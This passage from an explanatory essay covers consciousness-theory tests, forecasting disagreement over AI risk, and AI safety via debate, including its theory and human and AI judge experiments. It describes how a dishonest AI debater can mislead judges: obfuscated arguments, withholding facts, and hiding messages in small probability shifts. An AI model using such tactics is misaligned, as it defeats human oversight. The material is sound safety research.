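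The first change has some justification, since someone whose attention has drifted may not notice an image vanish. Gibbons and colleagues plan to look for signs that this happens on some trials, but they mention a memory test suggesting that people in the human study were aware of the images throughout. The second change makes the experiment less informative about timing, because both theories now predict lasting activity, though not in all the same places.

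A failed prediction counts less against a theory if its supporters made it with less confidence. Suppose the workspace theory gives the second burst a 95% chance and its rival gives it 5%. If the burst doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 19 to 1 against the workspace theory. If its supporters had lowered their 95% to 60%, the ratio against them would be only about 2.4 to 1. If the burst does appear, the lower figure reduces the ratio in their favour only from 19 to 12.

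The workspace theory's supporters retreated despite agreeing in advance, but the agreement made their retreat easy to see, because anyone can compare the two plans. Hooke, by contrast, never worked out in advance what his theory of light implied for Newton's second prism. IIT's supporters have so far stuck more closely to the prediction they failed, since they still need lasting synchrony to pass the animal study.

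Ferrante and colleagues had expected retreats of this kind. They pointed out that each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a proposal about how the brain implements that core. The experiment tested only these proposals, so supporters could change them and keep the cores.

### Is one of the theories pseudoscience?

Before the study appeared in *Nature*, some researchers argued that it should not have treated IIT as a serious contender. The New York Times (2025) reports that the consortium presented its results in June 2023. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a rival theory, reviewed the paper for the journal that July and doubted that it tested the theories meaningfully. In September, Lau and others called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter with 124 signatories. They objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims,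 and that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious. In 2025 they set out their case in more detail in *Nature Neuroscience*, where Tononi and colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

"Pseudoscience" seems too strong for a theory whose supporters registered a prediction, let neutral researchers test it and acknowledged that the results did not confirm it. But the critics were right that the experiment did not test the theory's central claim. Nobody can currently calculate phi for something as complex as a human brain. IIT's supporters chose the back of the brain because its dense, grid-like connections seemed likely to produce a high phi. If they were wrong about the anatomy, they could look for a high phi elsewhere.

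Joel Snyder, another critic, added that other theories could have made the same predictions. This applies to the workspace theory too, because some of its rivals also give the front of the brain a central role. A failed prediction about the front therefore counts against several theories, and a successful one does little to distinguish them. This makes it hard to pick a winner, but is less of a problem if the aim is to find out what the front of the brain does.

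### Has the field moved since?

The *Nature* study has not ended the dispute. Lau told The New York Times that the results did not seem to have "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, who was much more positive about the study, said the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

In 2025 the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* reported that the consortium was analysing a second large experiment. An animal study should be a stronger test in one respect, because the researchers will interfere with the front of the brain instead of only recording from it. They will use light to silence cells there in mice, then check whether areas further back still carry information about the image. The workspace theory predicts that this information will weaken, while IIT predicts that it will survive.

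Another group is trying to make the scoring less subjective. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an experiment on IIT's prediction that differences in the brain's wiring distort how people experience space, even where there is no neural activity. The group will use Bayesian methods to combine the results with those of its other experiments and compare the theories on all their registered predictions. The *Nature* study had no such method and called for one.

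Some researchers doubt that more tests of this kind will help. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the *Nature* study, write in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the field seems to have "hit a snag". They blame the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. Both theories made predictions about what the brain does while an image stays in view, so giving up that assumption could change what the results mean. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a commentary from October 2026, puts more of the blame on the measurements. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a paper published the same month in which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that the grand theories have not proved their worth. So the two theories' failures may have done more to make people doubt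 the contest itself than to make them switch sides.

### A disagreement about AI risk

Rivals can also use this approach to find out whether any test would bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried this with people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. A forecasting tournament in 2022 had found large disagreements about such risks between specialists and generalist forecasters. To find out why, the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. One group consisted of specialists concerned about AI, and the other mainly of "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of prediction, who were sceptical of the danger.

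In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. To reach the concerned group's estimate, a sceptic would need about eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

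The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public copy of its data and code, includes each person's estimate of the risk depending on how each question turns out. From such estimates one can work out how far apart two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If a "yes" has probability p, this is

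p × (gap after a yes) + (1 − p) × (gap after a no).

Suppose Ana puts the risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. If they agree on the probability of a "yes", they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average, even if it might move either of them a lot. This is because each person's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's present estimate.

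Now suppose that Ana gives a "yes" an 80% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Ana would go up to 22.5% after a "yes" and down to 10% after a "no", while Ben would go to 0.5% after a "yes" and about 0.06% after a "no". A "no" would halve the gap, but a "yes" would widen it from about 20 percentage points to 22, even though it would surprise Ben, not Ana. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides expect different answers, which is also what makes an experiment crucial, but even then it may narrow the gap only slightly.

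The participants' questions had this problem. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. This figure is rough because there were only 22 participants, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was not about what would happen by 2030.

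The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. The longer period and wider range of harms make these figures hard to compare directly with the shorter-term ones. Still, many sceptics evidently took the danger seriously but thought it was further off.

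The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The METR question can stay open until 2030, and no one seems to have published a result that settles it yet, or a follow-up on whether the same 22 people have changed their views.

Some predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 scoring showed both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI systems went on to achieve. That is a good reason to trust their short-term forecasts of AI progress less. But it need not change the sceptics' estimates of catastrophic risk much, because they can accept that AI is improving faster than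 expected and still think a catastrophe this century is very unlikely.

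## What does AI debate assume about decisive tests?

The people who disagreed about AI risk struggled to find a question whose answer would bring their views much closer. AI debate routinely needs such questions, because the judge decides the whole dispute by checking one final claim. Computer scientists have proved that this works for a very wide range of problems. But the proofs assume that an argument can be divided into parts that someone can check, and arguments about the physical world often can't be divided this way.

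### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. The basic version goes like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
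5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The systems improve by debating copies of themselves, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. Once the systems are trained, people can ask them for the answer without a debate.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, instead of listing everything in favour of each place. Irving and colleagues compare judging such a debate to watching two professionals play one game of Go. An amateur can't judge the individual moves,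 but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth. The paper does not claim to have shown this for human judges, and says experiments are needed to find out.

### A disagreement about 1,024 numbers

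The claim is easiest to believe when the question splits neatly into smaller ones. Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries. Alice says they add up to £70,000, which is correct, and Bob says £70,090. The judge has time to look at only one entry.

In each round, both debaters state the sums of the two halves of the entries in dispute. Each debater's two sums must add up to their earlier total. If the debaters' totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they continue with a half they disagree about. Ten rounds narrow a dispute over 1,024 entries to a single entry.

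| Round | Entries in dispute | Alice's sum | Bob's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | £70,000 | £70,090 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | £36,200 | £36,290 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | £17,900 | £17,990 |
| 3 | 513 to 640 | £8,850 | £8,940 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 613 to 614 | £82 | £172 |
| 10 | 613 | £45 | £135 |

The judge looks up entry 613, finds £45 and declares Alice the winner. Bob could have put his extra £90 in another entry or split it between several, but he could not get rid of it. Altogether the judge has done twenty small additions and read one entry.

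A more ambitious example from Irving and colleagues is counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. Nobody could test every number of up to 300 digits, but halving the range about 1,000 times reduces a dispute over the count to a dispute over whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can check quickly.

Checking entry 613 is close to a decisive experiment. The debaters have predicted what the judge will find, and the judge has checked the arithmetic that connects the entry to the total. The only remaining auxiliary assumption is that the judge can read the ledger correctly.

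The result still doesn't prove that Alice's total is right. If she and Bob had both misread entry 40 the same way, they would never have argued about it, and she could have won with a wrong total. Training is supposed to discourage shared errors like this, because a debater who gave the true total would beat either of them. But that works only if one of the debaters can find it.

### What the theory proves

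Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to prove a general version of this. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that, with the best possible play on both sides, debate lets this judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

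The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best move, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the question has a precise mathematical definition. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They used cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger, Alice would write down the running total after each entry, Bob would name a line, and the judge would check that the total on that line equals the previous total plus the new entry.

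If the calculation consists of s elementary yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. The logarithm is the cost of reading which step Bob named, and the other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. A calculation of about a million steps therefore requires 23 bits, and one of about a billion requires 33.

For every problem that efficient debates can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. It can't be much smaller, because a judge who reads very few bits can't take account of every relevant part of the question. But the debaters are again assumed to be all-powerful. Alice may have to write a very long transcript, and Bob must be able to find any mistake in it.

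### A judge who sees only a few facts

The judge of the ledger reads only one entry but also hears sums that cover every entry. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses an early model of debate to show what can go wrong without such sums. In its "feature debates", the world is a list of separate facts, and each debater can reveal only N of them. The debaters can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge then updates on the revealed facts by Bayes' rule.

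If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. With one more relevant fact, the verdict can be as wrong as possible in the worst case. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a machine passed all six of its safety checks, but she has only five turns to reveal the results. If the judge initially thinks each check was as likely to fail as to pass, then after seeing five passes the judge still gives Alice's claim only a 50% chance of being true. Bob can keep the judge at 50% without saying anything false, by not mentioning the sixth check.

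A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns by raising unlikely problems that take time to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign if the result changes a lot depending on who speaks last.

Debates do better in this model when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, since each one multiplies the judge's odds. But a time limit can still hide how one-sided the evidence is. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the Earth is flattened, and five facts each double those odds while two each halve them. All seven together give odds of 8 to 1. If each debater can reveal only two, the judge ends up back at even odds.

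Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, such as the sums in the ledger, are probably critical to making debate work, because they commit a debater to something the opponent can test. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues supports this. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters, one honest and one assigned to lie, took turns choosing which pixels it saw. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit. Naming a digit in advance limited the liar's later options, much as registering predictions limits scientists'.

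### Mistakes that nobody can find

In the ledger, Alice knows the correct sum of every half, so she always knows where Bob is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters often lack this knowledge in practice. They had people debate physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters learned to build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, although neither knew which step contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

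Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, so it has factors, but there is no known fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't say which. If she guesses, the dishonest debater splits that part again.

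If the honest debater guessed at random, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching one bad entry after ten halvings. Finding a factor of RSA-2048 could take about a thousand halvings, so with guessing, the final claim that the judge checks would almost always be true, and the liar would win.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might learn to distrust this trick, because proving that a number isn't prime looks so different from searching for its factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps all being true, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Experts also know many things for reasons they can't fully write down, such as having seen hundreds of similar cases. Their justification to a layperson may therefore be as long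 and hard to check as a dishonest argument.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough that a random search would probably find any mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong.

One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then always win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the judge still checks only a few steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human could judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

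### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes a form of debate for long arguments in which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she said, and later rounds are worth more.

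Suppose Alice says that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one does, but not which. Bob gives each range a 10% chance. Whichever range Alice chooses probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his next estimates are off by about 1 point. Alice gains almost nothing, because she can't find the range with the factor either. In the older kind of debate, she would have won because neither debater could find it.

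If Alice is honest and can answer every subclaim, Bob can't beat her by making up low probabilities. His estimates will eventually contradict each other or the human's judgement, and the larger rewards in later rounds make up for anything she lost earlier. This result also requires a condition called stability.

Suppose someone changes the correct answers to some of the subclaims at random, in any pattern, but so that each answer has a probability of at most ε of being changed. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

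probability that the overall conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|
| All of 100 steps must be true | 100 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 66 do | just under 4 |
| Any one of three surveys is enough, and all three support it | 1 |

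In the third row, 17 of the 66 favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 17 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 17/66 probability of being changed, so ρ is 66/17. In the first row, changing one step at random always overturns the conclusion, although each step has only a 1% chance of being chosen.

The stability condition therefore excludes questions for which every argument the honest prover can find has a large ρ somewhere. Examples include a long proof in which every line matters and a vote with a majority of one. A question can still meet the condition when some arguments for its answer are fragile, because the prover needs only one stable argument whose subclaims she can all answer.

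Alice may lose when no stable argument is available, even if she is right. But a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, because Bob can always respond with cautious probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. The drawback is that the judge will reject some true answers along with the false ones that look like them.

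The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. The number of subclaims in each round must stay small, because each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's work by roughly eight. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

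### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method that covers the same kind of question. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes, using a measure that matches ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring the more important ones, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

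If Alice says that two thirds of the relevant papers support her but she doesn't actually have a majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support must be bad. A paper Bob picks from these at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being bad. But if she says that 50 out of 99 support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her argument is too fragile.

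With a limit of ρ and d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each stage, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 of them.

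This guarantee holds for each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues think should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

They also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d stages, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ looks at the evidence. The ledger argument is fragile in this sense. A total is right only if both halves are, so ρ is 2, and ten rounds give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which means someone on the honest side has to read every entry. The judge needs to read only one because Bob or Alice can easily read the whole ledger, but nobody can check all the possible factors of RSA-2048.

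### What else the judge learns

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the honest debater wins. But that debater could have chosen its evidence to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame, a claim nobody had asked about and the opponent had no reason to dispute.

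In the 2023 version of debate, Alice states probabilities and the judge punishes only errors above a certain size. Holland and colleagues analysed how she could exploit this tolerance. If she shifts every probability slightly in one direction, she stays within the tolerance and wins about as often as before, but the shifts can carry a hidden message, which can hold more information the more rounds there are. Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting the opponent challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can expose a consistent shift about a tenth the size of the smallest shift that a single round can expose, but the judge has to do more work.

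The same thing could happen in a debate about the Earth's shape. A debater could correctly argue that the Earth is flattened at the poles, but describe the surveys as if they also proved Newton's theory of gravity, although Huygens had predicted the flattening without it.

### Replacing the ledger with the Earth

The Lapland survey illustrates what the theory leaves out, although none of these papers compares final claims with the crucial experiments of the eighteenth century. Suppose Alice says that the Earth is flattened and Bob says that it is elongated. Alice cites Maupertuis's finding that a degree of latitude is longer in Lapland than near Paris. Bob accepts the distance Maupertuis measured but disputes the latitudes. Alice says that they came from an excellent zenith sector, and Bob says that its zero mark moved on the journey between the two stations. They have narrowed their disagreement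 to a small final claim, that the instrument was aligned at both stations.

The judge could settle the ledger dispute by reading the right page, but no equivalent record exists here, because Maupertuis's party never reversed the sector to check it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the coin. Alice could offer indirect evidence, such as the second set of observations in the spring. But Bob could ask whether the same fault affected those too, which would leave the judge with another unresolved question.

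Suppose the judge could go back and inspect the sector. If Leinberg's reconstruction is right, its zero had moved by nearly 8 arc-seconds, so the judge would find Alice's final claim false and award the debate to Bob, even though he was wrong about the Earth. An honest debater in the ledger example can't lose this way, because someone with the right total never has to defend a wrong entry. In science, though, people often reach true conclusions by arguments that contain mistakes.

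Alice could have made the safer claim that the total error was too small to reverse the result, which was true even on Leinberg's figures. This claim didn't require the sector to be perfectly aligned. The stability condition favours arguments like this, which survive small errors, but Alice would still need evidence that the error was that small.

The theory allows for observations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an "oracle" that answers questions, and in their 2023 paper the oracle can also represent sensor readings and other responses from nature. If its answers vary at random, the judge asks the same question several times and averages the answers. This works as long as small changes in the oracle's probabilities can't greatly change the final answer.

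Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so several people read the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. This settles how people would judge the study, but their judgment could be wrong if they all tend to miss the same thing. Averaging their answers doesn't correct a shared error, just as reading Maupertuis's sector a hundred times would not have revealed that its zero had moved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

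So the theory deals with only part of Duhem's problem. When an argument fails and all its assumptions have been stated, debate is a good way to find the false one. A capable opponent can point to it, and if nobody knows where it is, the newer methods can still work for robust arguments. But Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor who can't take the patient apart, whereas the theory assumes that every argument can be taken apart like a watch and that both sides agree on how the parts determine the answer. If the argument depends on an unstated assumption, such as that nothing had tilted the plumb line in Lapland, neither debater can choose it for the next round.

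The theory also avoids most of Duhem's worry about missing rivals by considering questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. In the original version of debate, the systems choose their own answers, so a system that knew of a third theory of light, better than both projectiles and waves in the ether, would have a good reason to propose it, since it could win by doing so. This incentive doesn't help if neither system has thought of the right theory.

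Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that questions fall into two groups. The answers to some, such as those settled by mathematical proof, depend on every step, and debaters could prove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Others rest on a lot of noisy evidence, as in much of empirical science, and would suit prover-estimator debate. The second group plausibly includes questions addressed by a large body of studies on a drug. But a single crucial experiment fits neither group. It is empirical, yet its conclusion usually depends on all its auxiliary assumptions being true, so its ρ is about as large as the number of assumptions.

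A second experiment with different assumptions makes such a conclusion stable. For example, once the two muon experiments had agreed with Wu's, the case against parity conservation held as long as any one of the three was sound.

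## Do debates correct judges who start out wrong?

The theory of debate assumes a judge who checks the final claim correctly. Real judges have their own opinions and usually know less about the subject than the debaters. In experiments, reading a debate has corrected more people than it has misled, but most of those who started out wrong stayed wrong. Results with AI judges vary a lot and seem to depend partly on whether the judge checks what the debaters tell it.

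### A text the judge couldn't see

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many of them, the adviser must defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

From 2022 to 2024, researchers often tested debate with questions about a long passage of text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had a passage that the judge couldn't see, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. So some of the early success came from debaters passing on evidence, which is useful but different from helping a judge weigh evidence that everyone has. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training AI systems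 to debate makes judges more accurate.

### Was there ever a supersonic airliner?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested more directly whether debate corrects mistaken judges. They chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, plus ten pairs of narrower statements to match. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned such flights.

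The study used 507 human judges, spread over five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, each person did the following:

1. They chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they started with the right general belief.
2. They chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the narrower statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words.
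4. They chose between the narrower statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, starting with the right general belief (47 of the 92) | 61.7% | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, starting with the wrong general belief (45 of the 92) | 20.0% | 44.4% | 0.163 |
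| Questioned a single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

Here p is the probability of a result at least this striking if there were no real effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. With a single adviser, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, but their accuracy did not improve.

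That is encouraging, but 92 people is a small group. They also happened to start ten points below the people who questioned an adviser, so they had more mistakes to correct. They finished only nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce between groups of this size.

Among people who started with the wrong general belief, debate corrected 13 on the narrower question and misled 2. On its own, this result would be strong evidence (p ≈ 0.007), but it isn't significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Even after the debate, this group's accuracy was slightly below chance.

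Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who answered a related question did about as well as people who answered the original one. But the related-question group scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the related-question group could have lost much of the benefit.

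The participants were also told not to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A web search would have settled this in seconds. The experiment therefore measured how well people judge arguments from reading alone, without the final check that the theory relies on.

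### Judges with views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser.

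Debate raised the accuracy of both groups of judges by about 7 points. The paper's abstract reports differences of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these compare debate with the single adviser. The mainstream difference is so large mainly because the adviser lowered those judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The sceptical difference is not significant according to the text (p = 0.2), although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

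Judges who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. In a debate, an opponent can object to the argument for the wrong answer.

However, the sceptical judges started only about two points behind the mainstream ones, so their general views had not made them much less accurate on these claims. Judges whose first answer was wrong provide a more informative test. Debate corrected 62% of these answers when the judge had little confidence in them, but only 33% when the judge was at least 70% confident. The single adviser corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

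### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Most of these already knew most of the answers, which left debate little to correct:

| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
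| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debate, though not significantly, and did significantly worse after hearing a single adviser, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Gemma, a much smaller model, ended up no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues made AI judges start out wrong by instructing them to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that stayed wrong may just have been playing its assigned role.

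Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

### Does the judge check?

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps a weaker AI system to decide if a stronger one has solved a problem correctly. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can mark. One copy of the stronger system proposes a solution, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (June 2026), they added mathematics problems and reported how much more accurate the judges were with debate than with a single adviser:

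| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 |
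| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) |

In the original study of code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. For example, if a critic names an input that supposedly makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program to check. This is much like the final claim in the theory. Of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

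Checking didn't fully protect the judges from a mistaken critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge nearly always checked on the programming problems, yet in the update its recall, one measure of accuracy, fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which probably explains part of the fall. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

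The critic could also agree with the solution, so nobody had to defend an answer they thought was false. One commenter on the update objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not a debate between adversaries. That seems right. The study shows that a second opinion helps a judge who can check it, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when one side is trying to mislead.

### Debaters that learn the judge's mistakes

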